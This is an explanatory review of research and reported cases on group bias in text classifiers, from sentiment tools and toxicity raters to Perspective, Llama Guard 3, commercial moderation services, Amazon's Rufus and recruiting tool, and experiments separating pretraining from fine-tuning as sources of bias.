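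The researchers tested word lists, trained classifiers and nine language models. They counted one kind of error when a tool labeled a negative post positive or the reverse, and another when it labeled an emotional post neutral. For the word lists and trained classifiers, they compared rates of the first kind of error between men's and women's posts for each tool and mood. The rate was significantly higher for men in 115 of 144 comparisons and significantly higher for women in none. All the language models also made more errors of both kinds on men's posts, though these were fairly small models that the team could run on its own computers.

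Human readers also do worse on men's texts. In another dataset, readers who guessed a writer's emotion from a description of an event were wrong 27.8% of the time for male writers and 23.6% for female writers. Smirnov and colleagues suspect that classifiers learn such mistakes from their training labels. That may be part of the explanation, but Thelwall's classifiers learned from the reviewers' own ratings and still did worse on men's reviews. The simplest explanation for both results is that men's texts contain less information about what the writer felt. If so, the gap is mostly noise in the sense that Chen and colleagues use, and more training data of the same kind will not close it.

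Even an innocent cause can lead to wrong conclusions. Suppose equal shares of women and men are sad, and a classifier misses 30% of the sad posts by women and 36% of those by men. A researcher who compares the two groups will find

0.70/0.64 − 1 ≈ 9%

more sadness among women, all of it produced by the classifier. Smirnov and colleagues made this calculation for every combination of tool and mood, and the false difference exceeded 10% in 48% of them. For comparison, they cite a study in which sadness on social media in the US rose by 40% after the death of the basketball player Kobe Bryant. But their formula compares a group of women with a group of men, which is the extreme case. In the example above, a sample that went from 50% to 60% women would show a rise in sadness of only about 1%.

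Age may matter too. Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2021), in *The Effect of Round-Trip Translation on Fairness in Sentiment Analysis*, divided Danish reviews from the site Trustpilot into six groups by the reviewer's gender and age. They measured how well classifiers found negative reviews, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

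For one of their best classifiers, F1 ranged from 0.64 to 0.75 across the six groups. They do not report which groups had the lowest and highest scores. Some of the difference is probably due to chance, because each group's test set has only roughly 250 to 420 negative reviews (about 5.5%). With so few, the lowest and highest scores would differ by about 0.05 even if the classifier worked equally well for every group.

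Christiansen and colleagues translated the test reviews into English and back, which smooths out individual style. This narrowed the gap for that same classifier from 0.108 to 0.098, but it did so by lowering F1 for everyone, to 0.71 for the best group and 0.61 for the worst.

### What women and men buy

Purchase records contain only a list of products, with no writing style. Luca, Beneduce and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Wears Prada*, used the Amazon purchases of 1,781 women and 1,668 men in the United States who did not share their accounts. The records cover 2018 to 2022 and average 272 items per person. They gave each list to five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked for the buyer's gender and a short explanation.

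F1 ranged from 0.67 for Llama 3.3 to 0.70 for Gemma 3. These scores are modest, but the degree depends on how F1 was calculated. A program that always answered "woman" would score 0.68 if F1 was calculated for women only, and 0.34 if it was averaged over both genders.

To see which products the models relied on, Luca and colleagues calculated the log odds ratio for each product category:

log OR = log [odds that a woman bought it / odds that a man bought it].

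A positive value means the product is associated with women, and a negative value means it is associated with men. The value was calculated once with the buyers' real genders and once with the genders a model had guessed.

| Product | Real genders | Gemma 3's guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Bras | 1.63 | 2.36 |
| Vehicle lift kits | 2.28 | −0.88 |
| DVD players | 1.83 | −1.08 |
| Accessories for powersport vehicles | 1.49 | −1.10 |
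| Medical supplies | −1.21 | 0.28 |

In the first row, women's odds of having bought a bra were about five times men's. Among the people Gemma 3 guessed were women, the odds were more than ten times those among the people it guessed were men, so its guesses exaggerate a real difference.

Exaggeration of this kind can come from having to give one answer, so it is not necessarily a sign of prejudice. Suppose 80 of every 100 buyers of a product are women, and nothing else on their lists indicates their gender. As with the one-word classifier, the most accurate approach is to give the same answer for all 100, here "woman", which links the product only to women. The exaggeration still does harm if a shop bases recommendations on these guesses, because the 20 men will get recommendations meant for women.

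The other rows are better evidence of stereotyping, because the models' guesses were in the wrong direction. All five models associated lift kits, DVD players and powersport accessories with men, and medical supplies with women, but the purchase records show the reverse. Some of the real figures are odd enough to doubt, though. Luca and colleagues tested many categories at the 5% level, which lets some chance results through, and a few buyers can decide the result for a rare product. If the link between women and lift kits is due to chance in this sample, the models may have been right about shoppers in general.

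The models' explanations are less ambiguous. Gemma 3 classified one man as a woman, and its explanation was based partly on his purchases of tooth whitener and skin cleanser, although 17.2% of the men in the data had bought such products. The same explanation listed books as gender-neutral, but another treated them as a sign that the buyer was a woman.

The researchers then also asked the models to give unbiased answers that did not rely on stereotypes. F1 fell by only 0.008 on average, and the models gave no usable answer in 2% to 7% of cases. The products most strongly tied to each gender changed. For women, Gemma 3's list now started with tea and backpacks instead of bras and skin serum, and for men it started with socks instead of computer hardware. But the strongest associations with men were no weaker than before. The instruction probably could not have achieved much more, because guessing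 someone's gender from their shopping relies on generalisations about what men and women buy.

### When the labels are biased

Toxicity labels come from raters, who may be biased against the way a group writes, whereas occupations, star ratings and customers' gender come from the people concerned or from their biographies. Most of the research on this bias concerns African American English, a dialect used by many but not all African Americans and by some other people.

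*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* compares classifiers trained on five collections of labelled tweets. The researchers ran each one on tweets by people whose language matched that of mostly black or mostly white neighbourhoods, according to the dialect program that Dodge and colleagues later used on C4. These are the shares that the classifiers flagged:

| How the training tweets were chosen | Class | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
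|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy's seventeen terms | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| The same source, labelled by activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Terms from Hatebase | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Terms from Hatebase | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Ten keywords and phrases | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Random sample plus Hatebase terms | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Random sample plus Hatebase terms | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

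The disparity occurred even with labels from feminist and anti-racist activists. The only significant difference in the other direction was in the first dataset, where the classifier flagged 0.1% of black-aligned tweets and 0.3% of white-aligned tweets as racist.

Nobody had labelled the tweets in this comparison, so these figures are not error rates. Perhaps more of the black-aligned tweets were offensive, or at least contained words that raters find offensive. The researchers tested this by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets containing the n-word spelled with a final "-a", most of the gaps narrowed and some reversed. The classifier trained on Hatebase terms now labelled 58% of the black-aligned tweets as hate speech, against 65% of the white-aligned ones. Among tweets containing "bitch", the hate-speech gap widened for the classifier in the last two rows, which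 labelled 7.4% of the black-aligned tweets as hate speech and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones. Vocabulary therefore accounts for only part of the disparity.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) calculated error rates on two of the same datasets in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. In the dataset collected with Hatebase terms, their classifier labelled as offensive 46.3% of the African American English tweets that raters had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0% for White-aligned English. Some of these errors are confusion between two kinds of abuse, because they include tweets that raters had labelled as hate speech. In the other dataset, the false positive rates for "abusive" were 26.0% for African American English and 4.5% for White-aligned English. The classifier for that dataset also failed to flag 30.5% of the White-aligned tweets that raters had labelled abusive, hateful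 or spam, but only 4.2% of those in African American English.

A classifier that infers abuse from dialect would produce both errors. Training on either dataset encourages that inference, because African American English correlates with the label "offensive" in the first (0.42) and "abusive" in the second (0.35). Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, grouped the second dataset's tweets by topic. Two topics were especially common among the abusive tweets, and one of them was strongly associated with the dialect.

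The dialect program could be partly responsible for these results, since it may identify African American English by the same words that raters find offensive. Sap and colleagues therefore also used tweets by people who had reported their own race. The classifier trained on the Hatebase tweets labeled African Americans' tweets "offensive" about 1.5 times as often as white people's. This test doesn't rely on the dialect program, but it also doesn't show how many of each group's tweets deserve the label. The researchers say they assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in each dialect.

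Their best evidence that the labels themselves are biased comes from an experiment in which they asked raters whether tweets could be offensive to anyone. In the control condition, raters answered "yes" for 42.5% of the tweets in African American English. The figure was 33.1% among other raters who were first told which dialect the tweet was probably in, and 30.1% when the instructions asked raters to consider the author's likely race. The text was the same each time, so classifiers trained on the different sets of labels would learn different standards. The experiment cannot establish which standard is right. Some raters may have answered "no" to avoid seeming prejudiced.

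Raters' opinions affect their labels, as do their instructions. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 people rated 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. More conservative raters were more likely to find African American English toxic. A second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, found weaker associations in the same direction. The choice of raters can therefore result in too many toxic labels on a group's ordinary speech and too few on abuse directed at that group.

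Testing a classifier against its raters' labels will probably understate its bias, because errors it copied from the raters count as correct answers. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 acceptable tweets in each dialect. If the raters mislabeled some of them as offensive and the classifier repeats those mistakes, the test won't count them as errors.

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
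|---|---|---|
| Acceptable tweets | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly labelled offensive, and flagged | 200 | 50 |
| Correctly labelled, but flagged | 80 of 800 | 95 of 950 |
| Measured false positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| True false positive rate | 28% | 14.5% |

The measured gap is zero and the true gap is 13.5 percentage points. By this reasoning, the large gaps that Sap and colleagues found in 2019 are probably still smaller than the true ones. A measured gap can also be too large if raters overlook real abuse, because a racist post that the classifier catches but the raters passed counts as a false positive.

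Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, read part of the test set for the larger of those two datasets and found many labelling errors. They tried several ways of training a less biased classifier on the existing labels, but the resulting classifiers still flagged some dialects disproportionately. Correcting the labels worked better. They used GPT-3 to translate tweets from African American English into White-aligned English, and if a classifier labelled the translation harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This correction is rough because the translation can remove a real insult and the classifier has biases of its own.

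### Llama Guard 3

Chatbot developers use safety classifiers, such as Llama Guard 3, to screen users' messages and models' answers. Meta built Llama Guard 3 on its language model Llama 3.1. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on HateBenchSet, a collection of 7,838 texts about 34 groups, before training their own hate-speech classifiers on synthetic text.

| Texts about | Precision | Recall | F1 |
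|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 94.7% | 85.1% | 89.6% |
| Origin | 93.4% | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Disability | 89.4% | 81.2% | 85.1% |
| Gender | 92.4% | 77.3% | 84.2% |
| Race | 87.7% | 79.5% | 83.4% |
| Sexuality | 84.4% | 73.0% | 78.3% |

Recall is lower than precision in every category. Llama Guard 3 missed 27% of the hateful texts about sexuality and 15% of those about religion.

The differences between individual groups are larger, and the scores are not always lowest for minorities. F1 was lowest for texts about straight people, at 63.5%, and highest for texts about Christians, at 92.8%. It was 73.8% for men, 79.1% for Native Americans and 80.2% for Asian people. Perhaps the classifier saw few examples of hate against straight people and men in training. That would fit the general pattern in which a classifier learns to treat a group's name as a sign of abuse, since the words "straight"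 and "men" seldom signal abuse.

But F1 is a poor measure for comparing groups, because it depends on how many of the texts are hateful. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of hateful texts and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Its F1 is 84% if half the texts about a group are hateful and 73% if a fifth are, though its error rates are the same. If HateBenchSet has fewer hateful texts about straight people than about Christians, some of the 29-point difference comes from the makeup of the test set. With an average of about 230 texts per group, small differences such as the one between Native Americans and Asian people can't be distinguished from chance.

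Language models wrote all the texts in HateBenchSet. Zhang and colleagues describe GPT-4's texts as coherent but formulaic, while those from an older model, OPT, include incomplete sentences and pieces of forum replies. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of only 55.5% on Measuring Hate Speech, a collection of comments that people posted on YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. That is about 30 points lower than on HateBenchSet, a much larger difference than the 11-point gap between religion and sexuality. The two collections also define hate differently, so the drop does not measure the effect of human writing alone. Still, it makes the group figures an unreliable guide to how Llama Guard 3 would treat the same groups in a real comment section.

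## What has been observed in systems in use

Companies run text classifiers on readers' comments, advertisements, job applications and shoppers' questions. They rarely publish error rates by group, so outsiders learn about bias by sending in test sentences or by hearing from people whose text the classifier rejected.

### Perspective's early scores

Jigsaw opened Perspective, its toxicity classifier, to websites in 2017. That August, Robyn Speer, who had built the deliberately simple classifier for ConceptNet, typed similar sentences into Perspective's public demo. The scores appeared in ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google*.

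| Sentence | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Hello, my name is Emily | 4% |
| Hello, my name is Shaniqua | 21% |
| Let's go get Italian food | 9% |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 29% |
| Christianity is a major world religion | 37% |
| Islam is a major world religion | 66% |

Speer assumed that Perspective used word2vec embeddings and treated their negative associations as toxicity. In April 2018, after hearing from the Perspective team, Speer acknowledged that this was wrong but still thought the model had learned the same biases. The team denied any inherent bias against non-white names. It said names such as "DeShawn" scored higher because of how the model handled words outside its vocabulary, and that the vocabulary included the typical white American names. A person called DeShawn would still get the higher score, whatever the reason, and unknown words can hardly explain the gap between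 "Christianity" and "Islam".

*Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* (Roberts, 2017) cites a toxicity score of 87% from Jigsaw's Perspective for "I am a gay black woman" and a very low one for "I am a man". Jigsaw replied that Perspective was an early-stage technology that would "naturally improve over time". It also changed the demo to label everything below a certain score "not toxic", but according to Speer, this left the model essentially unchanged.

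A high score does harm only if a website acts on it. Jigsaw told VentureBeat that most users set their cut-off between 0.7 and 0.9. The sentence about Mexican food would pass at any cut-off in that range, while "I am a gay black woman" would be flagged at most of them. None of these tests measured how many real comments a website held back.

The percentages are also easy to misread. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. They explain that Jigsaw scaled the scores to a collection in which half the comments were toxic. If a score s were accurate for that collection, then on a website where a share π of the comments is toxic

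odds of being toxic = s/(1 − s) × π/(1 − π).

With π at 10%, a score of 0.29 means a 4% chance of being toxic, and a score of 0.87 means 43%.

### Jigsaw's explanation

Google's developer page *Pinpointing the Bias* describes Jigsaw's search for the cause. Before release, the team had checked the raters' labels, and the model had done well on its test set. After users reported false positives, the team checked again and found that most training comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were toxic. The labels were correct, so Google attributes the false positives to a shortage of harmless comments containing those terms, as Dixon and colleagues did. A person familiar with Jigsaw gave Roberts much the same explanation.

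Google's summary is better evidence than an outsider's guess because Jigsaw could read the training comments. The word "most" is still surprising, because in the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues counted, it holds for "gay" but not for "Muslim" or "black", where the calculated shares were 19% and 11%. Either Perspective learned from more skewed comments or Google's summary is imprecise.

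Jigsaw was unusually open about the problem. In a slide presentation, it illustrated the result of naive training with the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today", which received a score of 0.82. The company also published the research by Dixon and colleagues, which added acceptable comments to the training data, and ran the public competition on unintended bias.

### Later tests, and the end of the service

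AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* reports a test of 198 phrases in three languages. "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32% for toxicity, but replacing "Black woman" with "French man" lowered the score to 3%. A comment ending "This is my story, as a gay man" scored 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French. AlgorithmWatch suspects that the training comments used the names of minorities as insults, but Google did not answer its detailed questions. The New York Times had run a similar test and warned its human moderators about the results.

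Fortune (2019) reported that Perspective often rated comments in African American English as toxic. The finding came from the same research in which Sap and colleagues measured error rates on labelled tweets. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* cites a test in which the same insult scored 0.97 in English but 0.10 in Hindi, leaving the targets of Hindi abuse unprotected.

Jigsaw retrained the model repeatedly without version numbers, so a score from one year is a poor guide to the same text's score the next year. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* reports the results of rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Some of Speer's examples may have improved in the same way, but nobody outside Jigsaw can tell which change to the training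 data was responsible.

It will soon be impossible to check these scores again because Perspective is closing. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will run until December 31, 2026, and that the company will not help users move to another one. Jigsaw attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced. The review team has saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

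### Five moderation services in 2024

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) compared Perspective with services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They sent about five million queries between March and August 2024, many of them altered versions of the same text. The table gives their error rates on 50,000 Civil Comments and on about 7,800 texts from ToxiGen, a largely machine-written collection in which most of the hate is implied and contains no slurs.

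| Service | Civil Comments: wrongly flagged | Civil Comments: missed | ToxiGen: wrongly flagged | ToxiGen: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

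One of the published figures for OpenAI on ToxiGen is probably wrong. Half the texts are hateful, so accuracy should equal one minus the average of the two error rates, which is 80.6%. The published accuracy is 70.3%, which would mean the service missed about 54% of the hateful texts rather than 33%. Perspective's good result on Civil Comments also calls for caution, because Jigsaw published that dataset and may have trained Perspective on similar comments.

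For differences between groups, Hartmann and colleagues report pinned AUC. They used equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts for every group, which avoids the distortion that led Borkan and colleagues to advise against the measure. These are the results on Civil Comments:

| Service | Women | Disabled people | Jews | Muslims | Black people | LGBTQ+ people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
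| Perspective | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Microsoft | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Google | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Four of the five services did worst on comments about Black and LGBTQ+ people. A low pinned AUC can come from missed hate or wrongful flagging, but a swap test with 34 pairs of terms points to wrongful flagging for LGBTQ+ people, whose terms raised the scores of every service. The word "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average compared with "straight". Terms for Latino people mostly lowered the scores. The services tended to miss hate against Latino and Asian people, and the researchers suspect that the training data contained too little of it. Most services also often missed hate against disabled people.

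On ToxiGen, the false positive rate of Google's service reached 99% for some groups. It flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jews, although half of the 400 were harmless. These errors may come from how the scores were used rather than from prejudice in the usual sense. The service also scores texts for subjects such as "Religion & belief", "Health" and "Finance", and Hartmann and colleagues took the highest score among the categories they judged relevant. If they counted the subject categories, the service would flag harmless texts about Judaism or disability for their subject. This would fit the words that contributed most to the false positives, which include "Hindu", "weapon" and "tax". However, the researchers say the high rate persisted in several configurations, so the choice of categories may not account for all of it.

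Two of the researchers also read about 2,000 of the errors. Neutral mentions of a group made up 27% of Microsoft's wrongful flags but only 6% of Perspective's, so Jigsaw's work on this error may have had some effect. The two researchers also found faults in the test labels, judging 13% of the texts that Perspective had "wrongly" flagged to be hateful.

A website that rents a classifier cannot retrain it but can correct its output. *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* (2024) describes a small model that takes the scores of three existing classifiers as its input. At first, the model gave a request for a meme celebrating Jewish culture a hate score of 0.39, and the same request about Catholic culture a score of 0.02. After the model was trained on examples balanced across groups, the scores dropped to 0.01 and 0. Its precision and recall on the original test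 set fell slightly. These results come from an experiment, and the method does not change the bias in the underlying classifiers.

### What an outsider can infer

Hartmann and colleagues had black-box access, meaning they could submit any text and see its score but could not see the model or its training data. This let them measure error rates. They could also estimate how much each word contributed on average by hiding many different combinations of words in a text and comparing the scores. These methods could show that a service relies on the word "gay", but not whether it learned this from abusive comments, raters' mistakes or a pretrained model. In their test data, 85% of the HateXplain sentences with neutral identity terms had the label "hate". If the companies trained on similar text, their classifiers would learn the association, but only Jigsaw has published enough to make this explanation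 more than a plausible guess.

People who see only removals know even less, since they get no score and cannot count the texts that went through.

### Facebook and clothes for disabled people

The New York Times' *Why Is Facebook Rejecting These Fashion Ads?* (2021) describes how Facebook's automated review kept mistaking adaptive clothing, which is designed for disabled people, for medical equipment. Facebook bans the promotion of medical products. It rejected an advertisement from one company, Mighty Well, for a hoodie that read "I am immunocompromised — Please give me space." At least six other small companies had similar trouble. Patti + Ricky, an online marketplace, said the system had flagged at least 200 of its roughly 1,000 adaptive products.

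The clearest case resembles a swap test. Yarrow, another brand, submitted four series of advertisements for trousers with a standing and a seated fit. Each time, Facebook approved the picture of a woman standing and rejected the one of a woman in a wheelchair. Yarrow appealed successfully and waited about ten days, but Facebook then rejected its next advertisement for the same reason. The system seems to have reacted to the wheelchair, so this case is not evidence about text classifiers. Mighty Well and Abilitee, a maker of insulin pump belts, had to change the wording of their advertisements to get them approved, which suggests that text mattered too. But Facebook did not tell advertisers which word or part of the image had caused a rejection.

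There is no comparison with how often Facebook wrongly rejected other clothes. Frier (2020), in *Facebook's AI is mistakenly banning some small business' ads*, reported that ordinary small firms were also losing advertisements by mistake. Some decisions looked erratic. For example, the system rejected one size of a Care + Wear shirt and accepted another. Still, it repeatedly rejected the companies' products under the same medical rule, which general unreliability does not explain well.

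Errors in Facebook's automated review hurt small businesses and disabled customers who never saw the products. Some firms gave up advertising on Facebook. Facebook apologised, restored several listings and said it was improving its systems. Two months later, brands told FashionUnited that getting past the automated review still took trial and error.

### Amazon's missing books

In April 2009, books with gay or lesbian themes, including some by James Baldwin and Gore Vidal, lost their sales rank on Amazon (The Washington Times, 2009). Many also disappeared from the main product search. From outside, this looked just like the effect of a classifier that had learned to treat "gay" as a sign of pornography.

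The available evidence suggests that a person made a cataloguing error. Amazon told the press that the error had affected 57,310 books, including titles on health and reproductive medicine. Gizmodo's *Amazon Employee Blames the French For The AmazonFail Glitch* reports an employee's account that a colleague in France had filled out a form incorrectly and marked over 50,000 items as "adult". According to The New Civil Rights Movement's *Amazon Flail*, the colleague had confused "adult", Amazon's term for pornography, with categories such as "erotic" and "sexuality".

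Amazon never confirmed this account. The Los Angeles Times' *Amazon expands on book glitch* reports that the company's spokesman neither answered a question about the cause nor explained why an illustrated book about the film "Milk" had vanished, although it seemed to belong to none of the affected categories. One author had already lost his rank in February and got it back about four weeks later. Amazon repaired the listings and promised to take steps to prevent a repeat. No source describes a trained classifier, so the case is not evidence of learned bias. But product classifiers often learn from catalogue categories, and one trained on Amazon's listings before the repair would have learned to label gay novels as adult material.

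### A shopping assistant and dialect

Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*. Rufus, which Amazon says it trained on its product catalogue, writes answers, but it also has to classify whether a message asks about the product on the page or calls for a new search.

The researchers started with questions that Amazon had suggested or that shoppers had asked. A rule-based program rewrote them in five dialects, including African American, Indian and Singaporean English. The researchers then made versions without capitals, without punctuation and with typing errors, and entered all 720 prompts into Rufus by hand. Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to prompts in those three dialects than to prompts in standard American English.

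Much of the problem came from questions that left out "is", which follows a regular rule of grammar in African American and Singaporean English. When questions about a specific product included the word, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered 6 of 108 incorrectly (6%). Without it, as in "This jacket machine washable?", Rufus got 25 of 36 wrong (69%) by searching for other products. The 36 prompts include several versions of the same questions, so the 69% is less certain than it looks, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. Because a program wrote the dialect versions, the test shows a bias against certain sentences but doesn't measure how often real speakers get a bad answer. Harvey and colleagues think training Rufus on such sentences could improve it dramatically.

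### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known case in hiring is a tool that Amazon began building in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) draws on interviews with five anonymous people who had worked on the tool or knew it from inside. Amazon's team in Edinburgh created 500 models for different jobs and locations and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past applicants' résumés.

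Amazon trained a hiring tool on résumés collected over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had noticed that the tool did not rate applicants for technical jobs neutrally. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

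Amazon edited the models to make them neutral towards the terms it had found, but could not rule out that they would discriminate in other ways. Other clues to gender remained, as they did in the web biographies from which De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted gendered words. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and its results seemed almost random. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

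The evidence linking bias in Amazon's recruiting tool to its training text comes from insiders, and that text was résumés, not scraped web pages. It is less certain that the tool harmed applicants. Amazon said its recruiters never used it "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Nobody has published error rates for men and women, or shown that a particular applicant missed out on a job because of the tool.

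## Experiments that trace where the bias comes from

Most text classifiers now start from a pretrained model, so their bias can come from the general text used in pretraining or from the labelled examples a developer adds later. The finished classifier's error rates reflect both, so researchers separate the two sources by changing one stage of training, keeping the rest the same and comparing the resulting classifiers. The source matters because new labelled examples may not undo what the model learned in pretraining.

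Researchers often call pretraining "upstream" and fine-tuning "downstream". An upstream repair can change the pretraining text (as data filters do), the pretraining procedure or the pretrained model's output, according to *How Far Can It Go?* (2023).

### Removing bias before fine-tuning

A typical experiment starts by measuring bias in a pretrained model. The researchers then alter the model to remove or add bias, fine-tune the original and altered versions on the same labelled data, and compare the gaps in error rates. If the classifier's bias comes from pretraining, altering the pretrained model should change that bias.

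Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested where bias comes from in classifiers built on RoBERTa. They fine-tuned the model to predict occupations from the *Bias in Bios* biographies, with the pronouns removed, and to find toxic comments in the Wikipedia data. To measure upstream bias, which is present before fine-tuning, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to "she" and "he" in sentences such as "she is a surgeon". For identity terms, they had the model complete sentences about each group and scored how negative the completions were.

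One of their alterations, SentDebias, finds the directions in which embeddings differ by gender and subtracts them:

ĥ = h − γ Σⱼ ⟨h, vⱼ⟩ vⱼ,

where h is the original embedding, the vⱼ are the gender directions and γ sets the strength. They also tried adding random noise to the embeddings, and skipping pretraining altogether by starting from random weights.

The occupation classifier stayed about as biased as before. Across the 28 occupations, its gaps without pretraining correlated at 0.93 with its gaps after normal pretraining. SentDebias reduced the upstream bias, but the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. For the Wikipedia comments, adding noise or skipping pretraining slightly lowered the median bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink.

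Steed and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each source contributes:

log(TPR for women / TPR for men) = β₀ + β₁ × upstream bias + β₂ × share of women in the occupation's biographies + adjustments for the model version and test sentence.

A 10% increase in the share of women was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio. A reduction in upstream bias as large as the one SentDebias achieved for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%. Upstream bias had more effect on the Wikipedia comments, where an increase of one standard deviation was associated with a 3.7% higher false positive rate. A 10% increase in the share of a term's mentions that were toxic was associated with a 6.3% higher rate. These last two figures are not directly comparable, because there is no basis for equating a 10% increase with one standard deviation.

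The Wikipedia results without pretraining also come from a poor classifier. It was 67.4% accurate, compared with 94.3% after pretraining. If 9.6% of the test comments were toxic, as in the original data, a program that flagged nothing would have been 90.4% accurate. The biographies make a fairer comparison because the two accuracies were closer, at 80.4% and 86.3%.

### Either source can be enough

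Steed and colleagues also changed the labelled data by deleting identity terms from the Wikipedia comments. Panda and colleagues did much the same in the experiment described earlier, but Steed and colleagues tried it both with and without pretraining. The table shows the correlation between the resulting classifiers' bias across identity terms and that of the ordinary classifier.

| | Identity terms left in | All identity terms deleted |
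|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 (the ordinary classifier) | 0.93 |
| Not pretrained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The pattern disappeared only when the researchers removed both sources. RoBERTa could learn from general text during pretraining that "gay" is often an insult, and when it wasn't pretrained, a few mentions of "gay" in the labelled comments were enough to produce the same biases. A correlation shows which terms fare worst but not how large the gaps are, and the bottom row depends on the poor classifier. Still, the table suggests that so many repairs fail because either stage can supply the same bias. A stage may therefore have been a cause even if removing its bias changes nothing.

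Balancing the labelled data did not help with the biographies either. When Steed and colleagues evened out the numbers of men and women in each occupation, the new gaps correlated at 0.94 with the old ones. This seems to conflict with their regression, in which the share of women explained most of the bias. They suggest that the share is only a proxy for differences in how biographies describe men and women, which balancing the numbers does not change.

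The best evidence that pretraining text matters comes from experiments that change it. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued RoBERTa's pretraining on left-leaning or right-leaning text from news sites or Reddit, after filtering out posts that looked hateful. They fine-tuned every version on the same hate-speech data with the same settings. The classifiers performed similarly overall but differed significantly in how well they detected hate speech against particular groups. Only the partisan text had changed, so it must have caused any difference beyond chance.

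### Bias in embeddings and bias in classifiers

Measuring associations in embeddings takes much less work than training a classifier and testing it on labelled text. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or a version of it for sentences. WEAT is the association test that Mishra and colleagues adapted for Amazon and Yelp reviews. WEAT scores are useful for predicting a classifier's bias only if the scores and the bias rise and fall together.

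Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made word2vec and fastText embeddings more or less biased and trained hundreds of models on them. Some models detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets, while others performed coreference, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. The researchers changed the bias either by removing up to 5% of the text before training the embeddings or by moving words closer together or further apart in the trained embeddings.

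They found a moderate positive correlation for coreference with word2vec, but none with fastText. For English hate speech, they found no overall relationship, although moving the words gave a positive correlation with the gap in recall and removing text gave a negative one. For Spanish, they found no positive correlation for hate against women. They did find one for hate against migrants, but attributed it to noise.

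WEAT did not reliably predict classifier bias in these experiments, but this does not show that embeddings are harmless. With unaltered embeddings from the same English tweets, the fastText classifier's precision was 10 points higher for hate against men than for hate against women, while the word2vec classifier's was 4 points lower. The choice of embedding seems to have reversed the bias.

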